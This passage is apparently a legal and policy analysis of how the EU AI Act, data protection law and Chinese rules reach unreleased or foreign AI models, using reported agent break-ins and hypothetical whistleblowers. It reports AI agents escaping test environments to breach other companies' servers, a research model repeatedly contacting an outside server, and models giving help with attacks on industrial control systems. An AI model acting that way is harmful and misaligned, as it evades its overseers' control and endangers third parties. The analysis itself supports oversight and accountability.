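An escaped agent's break-in at a European company would count as output used in the EU only if someone had intended it, because Recital 22 narrows the rule to output that is "intended to be used in the Union". The output argument would also extend the Act to software tools at companies all over the world. If code from an internal agent in San Francisco ended up in an app that Europeans download, the agent's output would be in use in the EU. Like the argument about staff, the output argument covers systems and doesn't by itself bring in Article 55.

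The memo also argues more generally that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, a company would have duties for its weaker in-house AI and none for its most powerful. That would be strange, but legislation can have strange results, especially when it borrows the structure of product safety law. Pistillo mentions a commentary that describes the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems, so the gap might be deliberate.

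### How far the research exemption stretches

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the research exemption in Article 2(6) might still exclude the model from the Act. OpenAI called its model a "research model", and the Act doesn't define scientific research.

The memo points out that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the company puts the model into service. It then takes definitions of both from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process.

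The AI equivalent of laboratory research would be small experiments, such as those on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly to study the problem. Work on faster training or better use of chips would be product-oriented. A large model that helps develop a company's next product would have trouble meeting the condition that science is its *sole* purpose.

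If a court accepted the comparison with REACH, a break-in would itself count against the company. Under the official guidance, conditions are controlled when measures are in place to minimise people's exposure to the substance. A model that gets from a test into another company's servers was evidently not under control in that sense.

But the comparison has limits, which Pistillo acknowledges. Scale is a poor test because some scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company's lawyers would surely cite it instead of a chemicals regulation. The word "sole" would still be a problem for them under either definition.

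### Siblings, pre-release models and permanent research tools

Companies keep models in-house for different reasons, and those reasons affect the legal answer.

Some unreleased models share a pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, with a model on sale. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies use for research because they don't refuse harmful requests. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a model begins with that run, a helpful-only version seems to be part of the same model as the one on sale. A company could object that further training had turned it into a new model, but this is still the AI Office's easiest case.

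While a company is testing a model before a planned release, Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model both favour the company. After the release, the company has to show that it dealt with risks from the model's whole life, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The Office could then ask about an accident months earlier. Article 52 gives the Commission a further argument, because it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training.

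However, if an accident is so bad that the company cancels the release, the duties may never begin, and the company could have fewer duties to the AI Office than one that sells a slightly safer model.

The hardest case is a model that the company never meant to sell. Its coverage depends entirely on the arguments about internal use. The wording of the exclusion also fits awkwardly, because it covers research "before" a model reaches the market and this model never will. The exclusion might last forever, or it might just as plausibly cover only the preparation of a future product and so not protect a permanent in-house tool.

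OpenAI's statement about the "broadest confirmed role" implies that other models also took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If one of them was already available to Europeans, the Office has a basis to act that doesn't depend on the research model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones. An accident involving only a model with no connection to the European market is an obvious example of one that might not have to be reported.

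### What the AI Office can't see

Even if the Act covers internal models in regular use, the Office would still have to find out about them. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use brings none of this scrutiny, so regulators know only what the company chooses to tell them.

A regulator therefore needs facts about a model's capabilities and uses to show that it has authority over the model, but it may not be able to demand those facts until it has shown that authority. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a proposed American law, under which a powerful internal system might go undetected "absent whistleblower disclosure or eventual external release". The EU's problem is milder because the AI Office knows who the leading developers are, but it doesn't necessarily know what they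 are running.

The Code of Practice gives the Office less information about models that are never placed on the market. Signatories must write a detailed Model Report, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, when they place a model on the market. For other models, the Office mostly gets the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

The company also decides when a change to a model is significant enough to require a new assessment. This is a particular weakness for internal models, because staff can retrain them or connect them to new tools every week. Each change may look trivial, and an experiment may gradually become a tool that everyone relies on. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

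Kwon and Casper say that the Code's rules on incidents apply over a model's entire life, so companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model. This seems too optimistic, because they also write that the Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope. A company that disputes that the Act covers its model would also dispute the duty to report. Kwon and Casper largely follow Apollo's memo on what the Act covers, so their view shouldn't count as a second, independent opinion.

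American state laws are clearer on this point. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to send the state regular summaries. It doesn't define "extensive" internal use, but the requirement is in the statute itself and doesn't have to be inferred from a recital.

### What the Commission did after the break-ins

The Commission took an expansive view of its rules from the start. Its July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, listed "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that the rules address. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It seems to have done so as a precaution, so the notification doesn't show that OpenAI accepts that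 the Act applies to its research models.

In the RubyGems case, by contrast, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, and Soares says the Act required a report. But Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so it is less certain than the headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rule.

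The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, thought the title understated their importance. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55. The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients. Huxiu puts the number at more than 30, but that probably includes a separate set of letters to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

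The safety requests covered how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. On 9 October the European Commission convened the Act's scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin.

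A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, though it is unclear whether those were the August letters or later ones about the incidents. Constantin summarises the story but cautions that her outlet had not verified it independently.

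Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption means the Act does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less definite. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation" and its central concepts concern entering a market. Even Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and believes the Office has the powers it needs, spoke of recalling "dangerous models placed on the EU market".

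The Commission's answer is its statement about the model's entire life, but that statement addresses only when the duties apply to a model the Act covers. A company can accept it and still maintain that the Act doesn't cover a research model at all. The requests for information don't settle the question either. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, so the Office can ask how they secure their test environments without taking a position on whether the Act covers unreleased models.

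In November, the Office asked the two companies for more detail. Uuk reports that the Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, recent incidents and the automation of AI research, the kind of internal use that worries Apollo.

The Commission already has a procedure for going further. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model and gets technical access to it. For cases that could end in a fine, the regulation also covers how proceedings are opened, the company's right to respond to preliminary findings and its access to the file. By early December the Commission had not announced any such proceedings over the break-ins. If it fines a company over an unreleased model, the company can challenge the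 decision before the EU's courts, which would then have to decide what "placing on the market" means.

### A report about an unreleased model

Suppose another employee, Owen, tests models in San Francisco. His company's newest research model keeps contacting a server outside its test environment, and his managers let the training continue. According to Huxiu, outside safety experts found something similar at OpenAI, where staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue.

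The AI Office can receive Owen's report whether or not the unreleased model is in scope. His company is a provider because of the models it sells, and the whistleblower tool also accepts reports of dangers that may not break any rule.

Whether the Office can act depends on facts that may seem dull to Owen, such as who uses the model and which office they use it in. The Office can't easily learn these facts from outside, so they could be more useful to it than his account of the strange behaviour.

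| Basis for authority over the model | What Owen would need to show | What it would give the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Released sibling | The model shares a pre-training run with one on sale in the EU | Article 55 duties now, unless the company shows that it is a new model |
| Later release | The company plans to sell the model in the EU | Questions about the tests, but probably only after release |
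| Own use | Staff in the EU already use it for work, as part of a system | Article 55 duties, if courts follow Recital 97 |
| Business use | Staff in the EU use it for the company's business | Article 55 duties, on a strained reading of "market" |
| Staff in Europe | An EU office uses the system | Authority over the system, with few duties attached |
| Output in Europe | People in the EU use results that the company meant them to have | Authority over the system, with few duties attached |
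| Strict reading | The company has released the model in the EU | Nothing until then |

If no related model is on sale, Owen's best evidence would be a log showing that engineers in Dublin have used the unreleased model for ordinary work since the spring. That would support the own-use argument and weaken a defence under Article 2(8), because the company would have put the system into service before the incident. If only a test team in San Francisco has used the model, the Office probably has no authority over it, however alarming its behaviour.

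The legal uncertainty matters less for retaliation protection. Owen, like Maya, has none under EU rules, but a colleague in Dublin who reported the same facts would need only reasonable grounds to believe that they concerned a breach to be protected. An employer would find it hard to call her belief unreasonable when the Commission claims authority over a model's entire life and published legal analysis supports her. If the agent had exposed personal data, she could report that too, because data protection law applies whether or not anyone has put the agent on the market.

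The Office could also act on Owen's report without first settling scope. It could ask his company how it isolates all its models during tests, and compare the answer with what he wrote. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the Office could check whether it has kept its promises. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested this approach to Soares. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable.

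A confrontation would be harder, because the Office's most severe power, taking a model off the European market, has no effect on a model that was never on it. Pandit also warned that a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He thought regulators should specify what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That order would be the useful one in Owen's case, but the company would have to carry it out in San Francisco, where the Office can't send anyone to check.

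## Chinese models sold or downloaded in Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and paying customers in the EU, so they have something to lose if they ignore a European authority. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that developed R1, has much less to lose. Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025), found that DeepSeek is established in China and has no offices elsewhere. Its chatbot is free, so the company probably has little European income that an authority could seize.

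European authorities have tried since that January to make DeepSeek follow their rules, mostly under data protection law. Their experience is the best available guide to what would happen if the AI Office received an insider report about a similar developer.

### Italy's order

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored them in China. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied on 29 January that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

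The Garante rejected this, because the GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. Its staff confirmed that the app was gone but found that people who had already registered could still log in on the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante's press release from the same day, called the company's reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

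The press release described the order as blocking DeepSeek, but the Garante addressed it only to the company and did not tell Italian internet providers to cut off the site. More than ten months later, on 10 December 2025, the chatbot still replied when AGCM officials asked it in Italian how it was. They recorded the reply for a dispute with another Italian regulator over whether DeepSeek is a search engine.

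*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force a year after the Garante issued it, and the Garante doesn't seem to have lifted it since. The order put DeepSeek's breaches on record but changed little for Italian users. DeepSeek had removed the app before the order, and the website and the downloadable weights stayed available.

The Garante can also fine a company that disobeys it, and it does fine foreign AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the American firm behind the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, partly for naming an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante does not seem to have announced a fine against DeepSeek.

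### What DeepSeek agreed to

DeepSeek did respond to AGCM, which opened a case in April 2025 over the chatbot's weak warnings about "hallucinations" (false or invented answers). DeepSeek asked to see the file, attended a hearing in September and offered to change its service. AGCM made the offer binding on 16 December. DeepSeek must show permanent warnings in Italian, display its terms of use in Italian to visitors from Italy, and work on reducing false answers. If it breaks these promises, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million.

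So one Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, while another was settling with it how to word its warnings to Italians.

Neither AGCM nor the Garante could collect a fine in China, so fear of a fine probably doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that a banner and a translation are cheap, whereas satisfying the Garante might mean changing where and how DeepSeek stores its users' data.

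DeepSeek also appointed an EU representative after a Greek order. The GDPR usually requires a company outside the EU that serves people inside it to have a representative there. DeepSeek had none, and Luxembourg's data protection authority complained that this made it "difficult, if not impossible" for people to exercise their rights. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint one, and a week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna. Authorities in about a dozen EU countries were asking questions about DeepSeek by then, so the Greek order may not have been the only reason.

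DeepSeek was much more cooperative in South Korea. Within days of the first inquiry it admitted that it had launched without considering Korean privacy law. It withdrew its app from the Korean stores in February 2025, named a local representative, and stopped sending users' prompts to a cloud company in Beijing. The app returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute this cooperation partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted the market. They add that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it launched R1, so overload may explain some of its slowness in Europe.

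The European market matters less to DeepSeek than regulators there might hope. DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release, even though its share of Western markets stayed low.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to remove its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so Kamp tried going through other companies (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

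On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone send such a notice to a platform, which must review it and decide whether to act. Apple and Google run their European app stores through Irish subsidiaries, so the notices at least went to companies that a European authority can reach.

Both companies refused to block the app. Kamp's office announced in its annual report for 2025, the *Jahresbericht* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, that it would use the platforms' internal complaint procedure and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body. No outcome seems to have become public since. The notice drew attention to the problem, but Germans could still download the app.

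Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that the method could turn Apple and Google into judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app might become "illegal" in one EU country but stay legal in another. Christakis and Raj also doubt Kamp's legal argument, which relies on the GDPR's rules on transferring data to other countries. Under official EU guidance, no such transfer occurs when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. That objection seems only partly right, because Kamp also complained that DeepSeek passes the data to other Chinese companies that process it. The same guidance treats that as a transfer if the sender is subject to the GDPR.

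### Three routes into Europe under the AI Act

The AI Office can order only a model's provider to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Who counts as the provider depends on how the model reaches Europe.

When a person in Spain uses DeepSeek's own website or app, DeepSeek is the provider of both the model and the chatbot built on it. The same goes for a company that pays for access through DeepSeek's API. The Act covers foreign providers even if their service is free, so DeepSeek could not repeat the answer it gave the Garante.

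The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat uploading a model to a public repository, such as Hugging Face, as one way of placing it on the market. The provider is the developer, not the site that stores the file. A developer can therefore have duties in the EU even if it has no European customers.

*A European host or modifier.* Suppose a cloud company in Lyon downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it from its own servers. The Chinese developer remains the model's provider unless the company changes the model substantially. If the company builds a chatbot on the model and sells it under its own name, it becomes the provider of that AI *system*. It then has duties such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't take on the developer's duty to document the model.

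The Commission makes an exception when a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model. It then treats the European firm that builds the model into a product as the model's provider. Tencent, another large Chinese developer, has excluded the EU in the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. A European company that used one of them anyway would breach the licence and could also become responsible for documenting a model whose training it knows little about.

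### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Article 54 gives the representative four main jobs:

- to check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
- to keep a copy of that documentation for ten years
- to hand over information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request
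- to cooperate with the Office in whatever action it takes over the model.

The Office can then write to the representative at an address in, for example, Vienna or Dublin and expect an answer. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the Office why. That could make it an unusual source of inside information, although a firm that represents companies for a living has a commercial reason not to investigate them closely.

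The representative is much less useful as a target for enforcement. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, so the AI Office couldn't simply fine a representative in Vienna for a developer's breach in Hangzhou. If a developer never appoints a representative, the Office has to write to the developer in China.

### The open-source exemption

Many Chinese developers don't need a representative, because the Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, so one that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

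An exempt provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on its model. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption ends if the model carries systemic risk. The developer then needs a representative and full documentation, and must also meet the duties in Article 55. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek put the cost of its training run at $5.6 million, while Western competitors typically spend hundreds of millions. If that figure is right, the model was probably below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

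The number of operations is easy to hide because usually only the developer knows it. A single invoice or training log from an insider could be enough to determine whether a model is exempt.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

European firms often train a downloaded model further on their own data, for example to make it better at German tax law. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it changes the model significantly. The main indicator is whether the additional training used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

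DeepSeek reported a training run of about two months, so a European firm would have to run a cluster of the same size for nearly three weeks to reach the one-third threshold. If the firm doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A firm that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for documenting its own changes, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the firm also takes on the heavier duties.

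The test is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on topics censored in China, a big change in behaviour for a small amount of training. The Commission calls its threshold indicative, so the AI Office could still argue that a change that took little computation was significant, though a company that relied on the guidelines would have a good counterargument.

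### The grace period

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. R1 was released in January 2025, so DeepSeek doesn't yet have to meet the Act's duties for that model. The duties already apply to models released after the cut-off.

Updates to older models are harder to classify. DeepSeek released V3.1 later in August 2025, after training its older V3 model further. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. That view helps the AI Office in Owen's case, but DeepSeek could use it to argue that V3.1 also gets V3's two extra years.

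### What Chinese developers have done so far

DeepSeek has a representative in Vienna under the GDPR, but that appointment doesn't cover the AI Act. The Act doesn't create a public register of representatives for general-purpose models, so a Chinese developer could have appointed one without announcing it. Developers whose open models are exempt from the requirement have had no reason to appoint one.

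No Chinese developer signed the Code of Practice when it opened in the summer of 2025, and none seems to have joined since. It is unclear whether any received one of the AI Office's formal requests in August 2026, because the Commission did not publish a full list of recipients.

The Commission could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing which providers outside the EU have a representative. That would also help European companies, which currently have to ask the developer.

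### A report about hidden test results

Jonas, a hypothetical engineer, works in Munich for a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The developer released the model in March 2026, so the grace period doesn't apply. It also offers the model through a free app and has no office in the EU. While fixing a technical problem, the developer's support team sends Jonas a folder that mistakenly includes internal test results. In one test, the model gave usable help with attacks on industrial control systems in four of ten attempts. According to the model's public description, it refused every time.

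Jonas can send the folder to the AI Office. He works in Germany and learned of the results through his job, so he has a much better chance of protection than an employee of the developer in China. He would still need reasonable grounds to believe the results concern a breach of EU law, and whether they do depends on the model's status.

If the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk, the developer had no duty under the AI Act to give its test results to anyone. Hiding them would not breach the Act's rules on models, but it may breach consumer law, as weak warnings might have in the AGCM case. The insider's folder would be most useful as evidence for designating the model as a systemic risk. Once the model was designated, the developer would have to test it properly, document the results and appoint a representative.

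Suppose the Commission does this and the developer doesn't answer its letters. There are three remedies left to consider.

Courts in EU countries would enforce a fine against a developer's property there, including money that European customers owe it. This developer gives its app away and has no European property, so the fine might never be paid. A fine would be a more serious threat to Alibaba, which runs cloud data centres in Germany and sells to European customers.

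*Removal from the app stores.* The AI Office would have a better chance than Kamp did of getting an app removed, because the Commission supervises Apple's and Google's app stores under the Digital Services Act and can fine both companies. The EU's general market surveillance rules, which cover AI systems, also let authorities require online services to take down or restrict access to a product that poses a serious risk, if nothing else works. Nobody has tested that power on a chatbot whose underlying model breaks the AI Act. Even if it worked, new users would be unable to download the app but could still use the website, as happened in Italy, unless the Office also got internet providers to block the site.

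Action by European hosts would affect the most people who use the model through businesses, but the Office can't simply order it. Its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled applies to the provider, and Jonas's employer is only a host. The Office could send Hugging Face a notice asking it to delete the weights, but Hugging Face could refuse, as Apple and Google did.

Still, a European host has reasons to act without an order. Its customers would leave if they learned about the test results. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules also treat software as a product. A company that builds a defective model into something it sells may have to compensate people for the damage, even if the defect came from a component it downloaded for free. Jonas's employer could stop offering the model within a day, which would do more for its customers than a fine would.

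The folder would also help here if the hosts could see it. The AI Office has to protect Jonas's identity and the developer's confidential information, so it may not be able to share the results. It could publish a general warning, as data protection authorities in Luxembourg and Lithuania did about DeepSeek, but companies would have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

### Why the copies survive

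Withdrawing a product normally stops shops from selling it, and a recall brings back the ones already sold. Both depend on someone knowing where the products are. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know where all the copies are, and it can't switch off or update a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

If Hugging Face deleted the files, nobody could download them from that page, but other users would already have uploaded copies, compressed versions and modified versions under different names. As far as copyright is concerned, people who already have R1 may keep using and sharing it under the MIT licence, which has no revocation clause.

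European authorities can still act against businesses that use a downloaded copy. A bank that runs the model for its customers is a deployer under the AI Act, and authorities know where to find it. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist with a copy at home has no duties under it. Using that copy to attack a water company would be a crime, but a withdrawal order would not prevent the attack.

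This makes the timing of a report more important than it was for Maya. Her company could remove the contractors' access at any time after her report, and doing so would still help. The last good time to report a problem with an open-weight model is before the upload, while the developer's managers can still delay the release. Jonas saw the test results only because his employer was already hosting the model, and the people who could have reported them in time were in China.

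## An employee of a Chinese AI lab

Lin, a hypothetical engineer, tests models at an AI lab in Hangzhou that plans to publish the weights of its newest model in two weeks. In her tests, the model wrote working attacks on power station control systems, and her manager left those results out of the lab's safety assessment. If Lin can get the release delayed, hosts like Jonas's employer won't have to decide what to do about the model.

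China has reporting hotlines, cash rewards for insiders and, in a few industries, bans on retaliation, but hardly any of this covers a dangerous AI model, which is what Lin would be reporting. Many outsiders assume that someone in Lin's position has no safe way to report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, comes close to that view and is too sweeping when it tells its graders that China "does not have a regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers".

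### Complaints about generative AI

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. A user who finds that a service breaks the Measures or another law may report it to the authorities. Each provider must also run its own complaints channel and publish how it handles complaints. The Measures don't mention employees, but Lin could complain as a user, since anyone can open an account.

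It is less clear what she could complain about, because the Measures mostly concern content. They forbid output that incites subversion or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography, and they require providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. The clause closest to Lin's case forbids providers from endangering others' physical or mental health. A provider must pass a security assessment before it opens a service that can influence public opinion. The technical standard for that assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, most about forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct or individual rights. Her manager therefore may not have broken any rule by leaving out the power-station tests.

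The Measures also exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Owen had a similar problem with the EU AI Act, though there the exclusion was open to argument. Publishing weights is borderline because it may not count as providing a service. If the lab also uses the model in its public chatbot, the Measures clearly apply to the chatbot.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a reporting centre that anyone can reach online or by calling 12377. The centre handles illegal and harmful online information, such as fraud, rumours, pornography and political content, so its staff would have no obvious category for Lin's report.

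The Cybersecurity Law gives her a better basis. Anyone may report acts that endanger network security to the CAC, the telecoms regulator or the police, and an authority that receives a report meant for another must pass it on. It must also keep the sender's details confidential and protect her lawful rights. But because the law covers *acts*, it fits a case where a model has already broken into a system better than one where a model is only capable of doing so.

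Rules on research ethics may suit Lin best, because they cover development as well as finished services. Under measures in force since December 2023, anyone may report unethical research to the institution doing it or to the authority in charge. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. Lin could argue that the lab should have sent its model for such a review, but an official might reply that a language model isn't a decision system. The measures also give her no remedy if the lab punishes her.

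The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses dangers like the one in Lin's case, including the use of AI for cyberattacks and the loss of human control. It encourages developers to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the Future of Life Institute classes it as non-binding guidance, so a lab can ignore it without breaking the law.

### Rewards for insiders in other industries

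Regulators in some other fields pay insiders for reports. The *Interim Measures on Rewards for Reporting Major Violations in Market Regulation*, in force since December 2021, set rewards at 1%, 3% or 5% of the resulting fine, depending on the quality of the evidence, up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000). Insiders can get more if the local finance department agrees. Shanghai's rules double their reward, and Beijing's municipal government proposed in July 2026 to add 10%.

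Anonymous informants can collect the national reward too, by agreeing on an identity code and a password with an official. Officials who leak an informant's identity or warn the company face disciplinary action or prosecution.

The rules cover only "major violations", meaning suspected crimes or conduct that the authorities punish with closure, loss of a licence or a large fine. They name food, medicines, industrial products and special equipment such as boilers and lifts. They also include a general category for violations that seriously endanger people's lives or property, but a danger that breaks no law doesn't qualify.

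Lin might do better to report the lab for dishonesty. If it advertises the model as safe after seeing her results, that could be false advertising, which market regulators punish. She would get a reward only after the regulators impose a penalty or refer the case for prosecution.

The food industry has the most developed system for insider reports. In July 2025 Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that a national website now takes reports from insiders at food businesses. Current staff, people who left less than a year ago, temporary workers and business partners can report anonymously or by name and track their reports. They can write to the company or directly to the regulator. The violations covered include expired ingredients, altered production dates and forged test reports. A draft notice on rewards for food insiders calls them "whistleblowers" (吹哨人). A laboratory technician at a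 dairy who saw a manager hide bad test results would have an obvious place to report this, whereas Lin has to work out which regulator might be interested.

Work safety has a similar system. In 2023 the Ministry of Emergency Management told its local offices to accept every report about work safety, normally finish each case within 60 days and protect the sender's identity. They must also forward reports that belong to another department. The ministry's list of industries includes mines, chemicals, fireworks, textiles and tobacco, but not software. Beijing's revised work-safety reward rules would expand coverage from one department to eight, and the new sectors include road transport and landscaping. Both lists are open-ended, so neither excludes AI, but an official would have to interpret them broadly to include it.

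China also raised its maximum reward for reports of securities violations to 1 million yuan in January 2026. Caixin Global's *China raises whistleblower rewards for securities violations to 1 million yuan* (2026) notes that informants must identify themselves. The reward could help an insider at a listed AI company that had misled its investors.

### If the lab dismisses her

The Food Safety Law bars a company from dismissing an employee or changing her contract because she reported the company. The Work Safety Law bars employers from dismissing workers or cutting their pay for criticising or reporting safety problems. Lin's lab is an employer under the Work Safety Law, but that law is about accidents during business operations, and a labour tribunal would probably not extend it to what a model can do.

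Lin would otherwise rely on the Labour Contract Law, which lets employers dismiss people only on listed grounds that they must prove in a dispute. If the employer fails, the employee can ask for her job back or for double the normal severance of one month's wages for each year of service. The law caps the monthly figure for high earners at three times the local average wage. After three years at the lab, Lin would get about six months of capped pay, which is unlikely to deter a well-funded AI company.

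The lab would also have a good defence if it fired the employee, because labs usually forbid staff to take documents out, and a serious breach of company rules is a lawful ground for dismissal. The Labour Contract Law has no general exception for employees who take documents to warn the authorities. China's Criminal Law punishes retaliation against informants, but only by state officials who abuse their power.

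Reporting inside China at least reduces the trade-secret risk. Officials who inspect AI services under the 2023 Measures must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. A 2020 draft of new trade-secret rules also exempted employees who had to reveal a secret to protect public safety or expose a crime, as long as they gave it to the authorities in confidence. The final *Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* took effect on 1 June 2026, and Lin should ask a lawyer whether they kept that exemption.

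### The case for staying with Chinese authorities

Chinese regulators could do much more with Lin's report than foreign regulators could. Under the 2023 Measures, they can inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. They can order it to fix a problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. During a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. A Chinese official could phone the lab's director the day the report arrived, while the AI Office might be writing to a company that, like DeepSeek, has no office in Europe.

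The Chinese government also has its own reasons to act, since the model could be used against a power station in Zhejiang as easily as one in Spain. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to set up whistleblower systems, and to reward and strictly protect people who expose major risks as well as serious violations. Food regulators have since built such a system, so someone who thinks domestic channels are enough could reasonably expect AI regulators to do the same.

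But the government that regulates Chinese labs also wants them to beat American ones, and local governments have invested in some of them. An official who delays a release that senior leaders are waiting for takes a career risk. Lin would also have more trouble finding an authority to act on the report if the danger fell mainly on foreigners, or if the lab had built the model for the state.

There seems to be no public case of a Chinese regulator acting on an AI insider's safety report. This is weak evidence that none has, for the same reason as with the AI Office's tool.

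Reporting to Chinese authorities seems the better choice for Lin, because her evidence concerns a danger within China and the lab hasn't yet released the model. A colleague who found a state agency misusing the model would have much less reason to trust those authorities.

### How insiders in other industries fared

Official figures suggest that Chinese workers often report problems. Companies' internal schemes received more than 12 million hazard reports in 2025, according to *2025年我国重特大事故为个位数* (2026), an article on 环球网, the website of the state-run *Global Times*. 环球网 also published twelve cases the emergency ministry had chosen as models. A worker at a food company in Liaoning received 2,000 yuan for noticing a wild cat stuck on a transformer, and one at a petrochemical plant in Jiangsu received 5,000 yuan for spotting a leaking propane pipe.

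The ministry picked these cases to advertise the scheme, and the companies wanted to know about the hazards. Lin's manager already knows about the hazard in her case and has decided to leave it out, so cases in which an insider embarrassed someone powerful are a better guide.

Some insiders' reports to Chinese authorities have benefited the public. In 2018 inspectors found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine, and Chinese media reported that an employee had tipped off the inspectors. The authorities fined the company 9.1 billion yuan and arrested its chairwoman.

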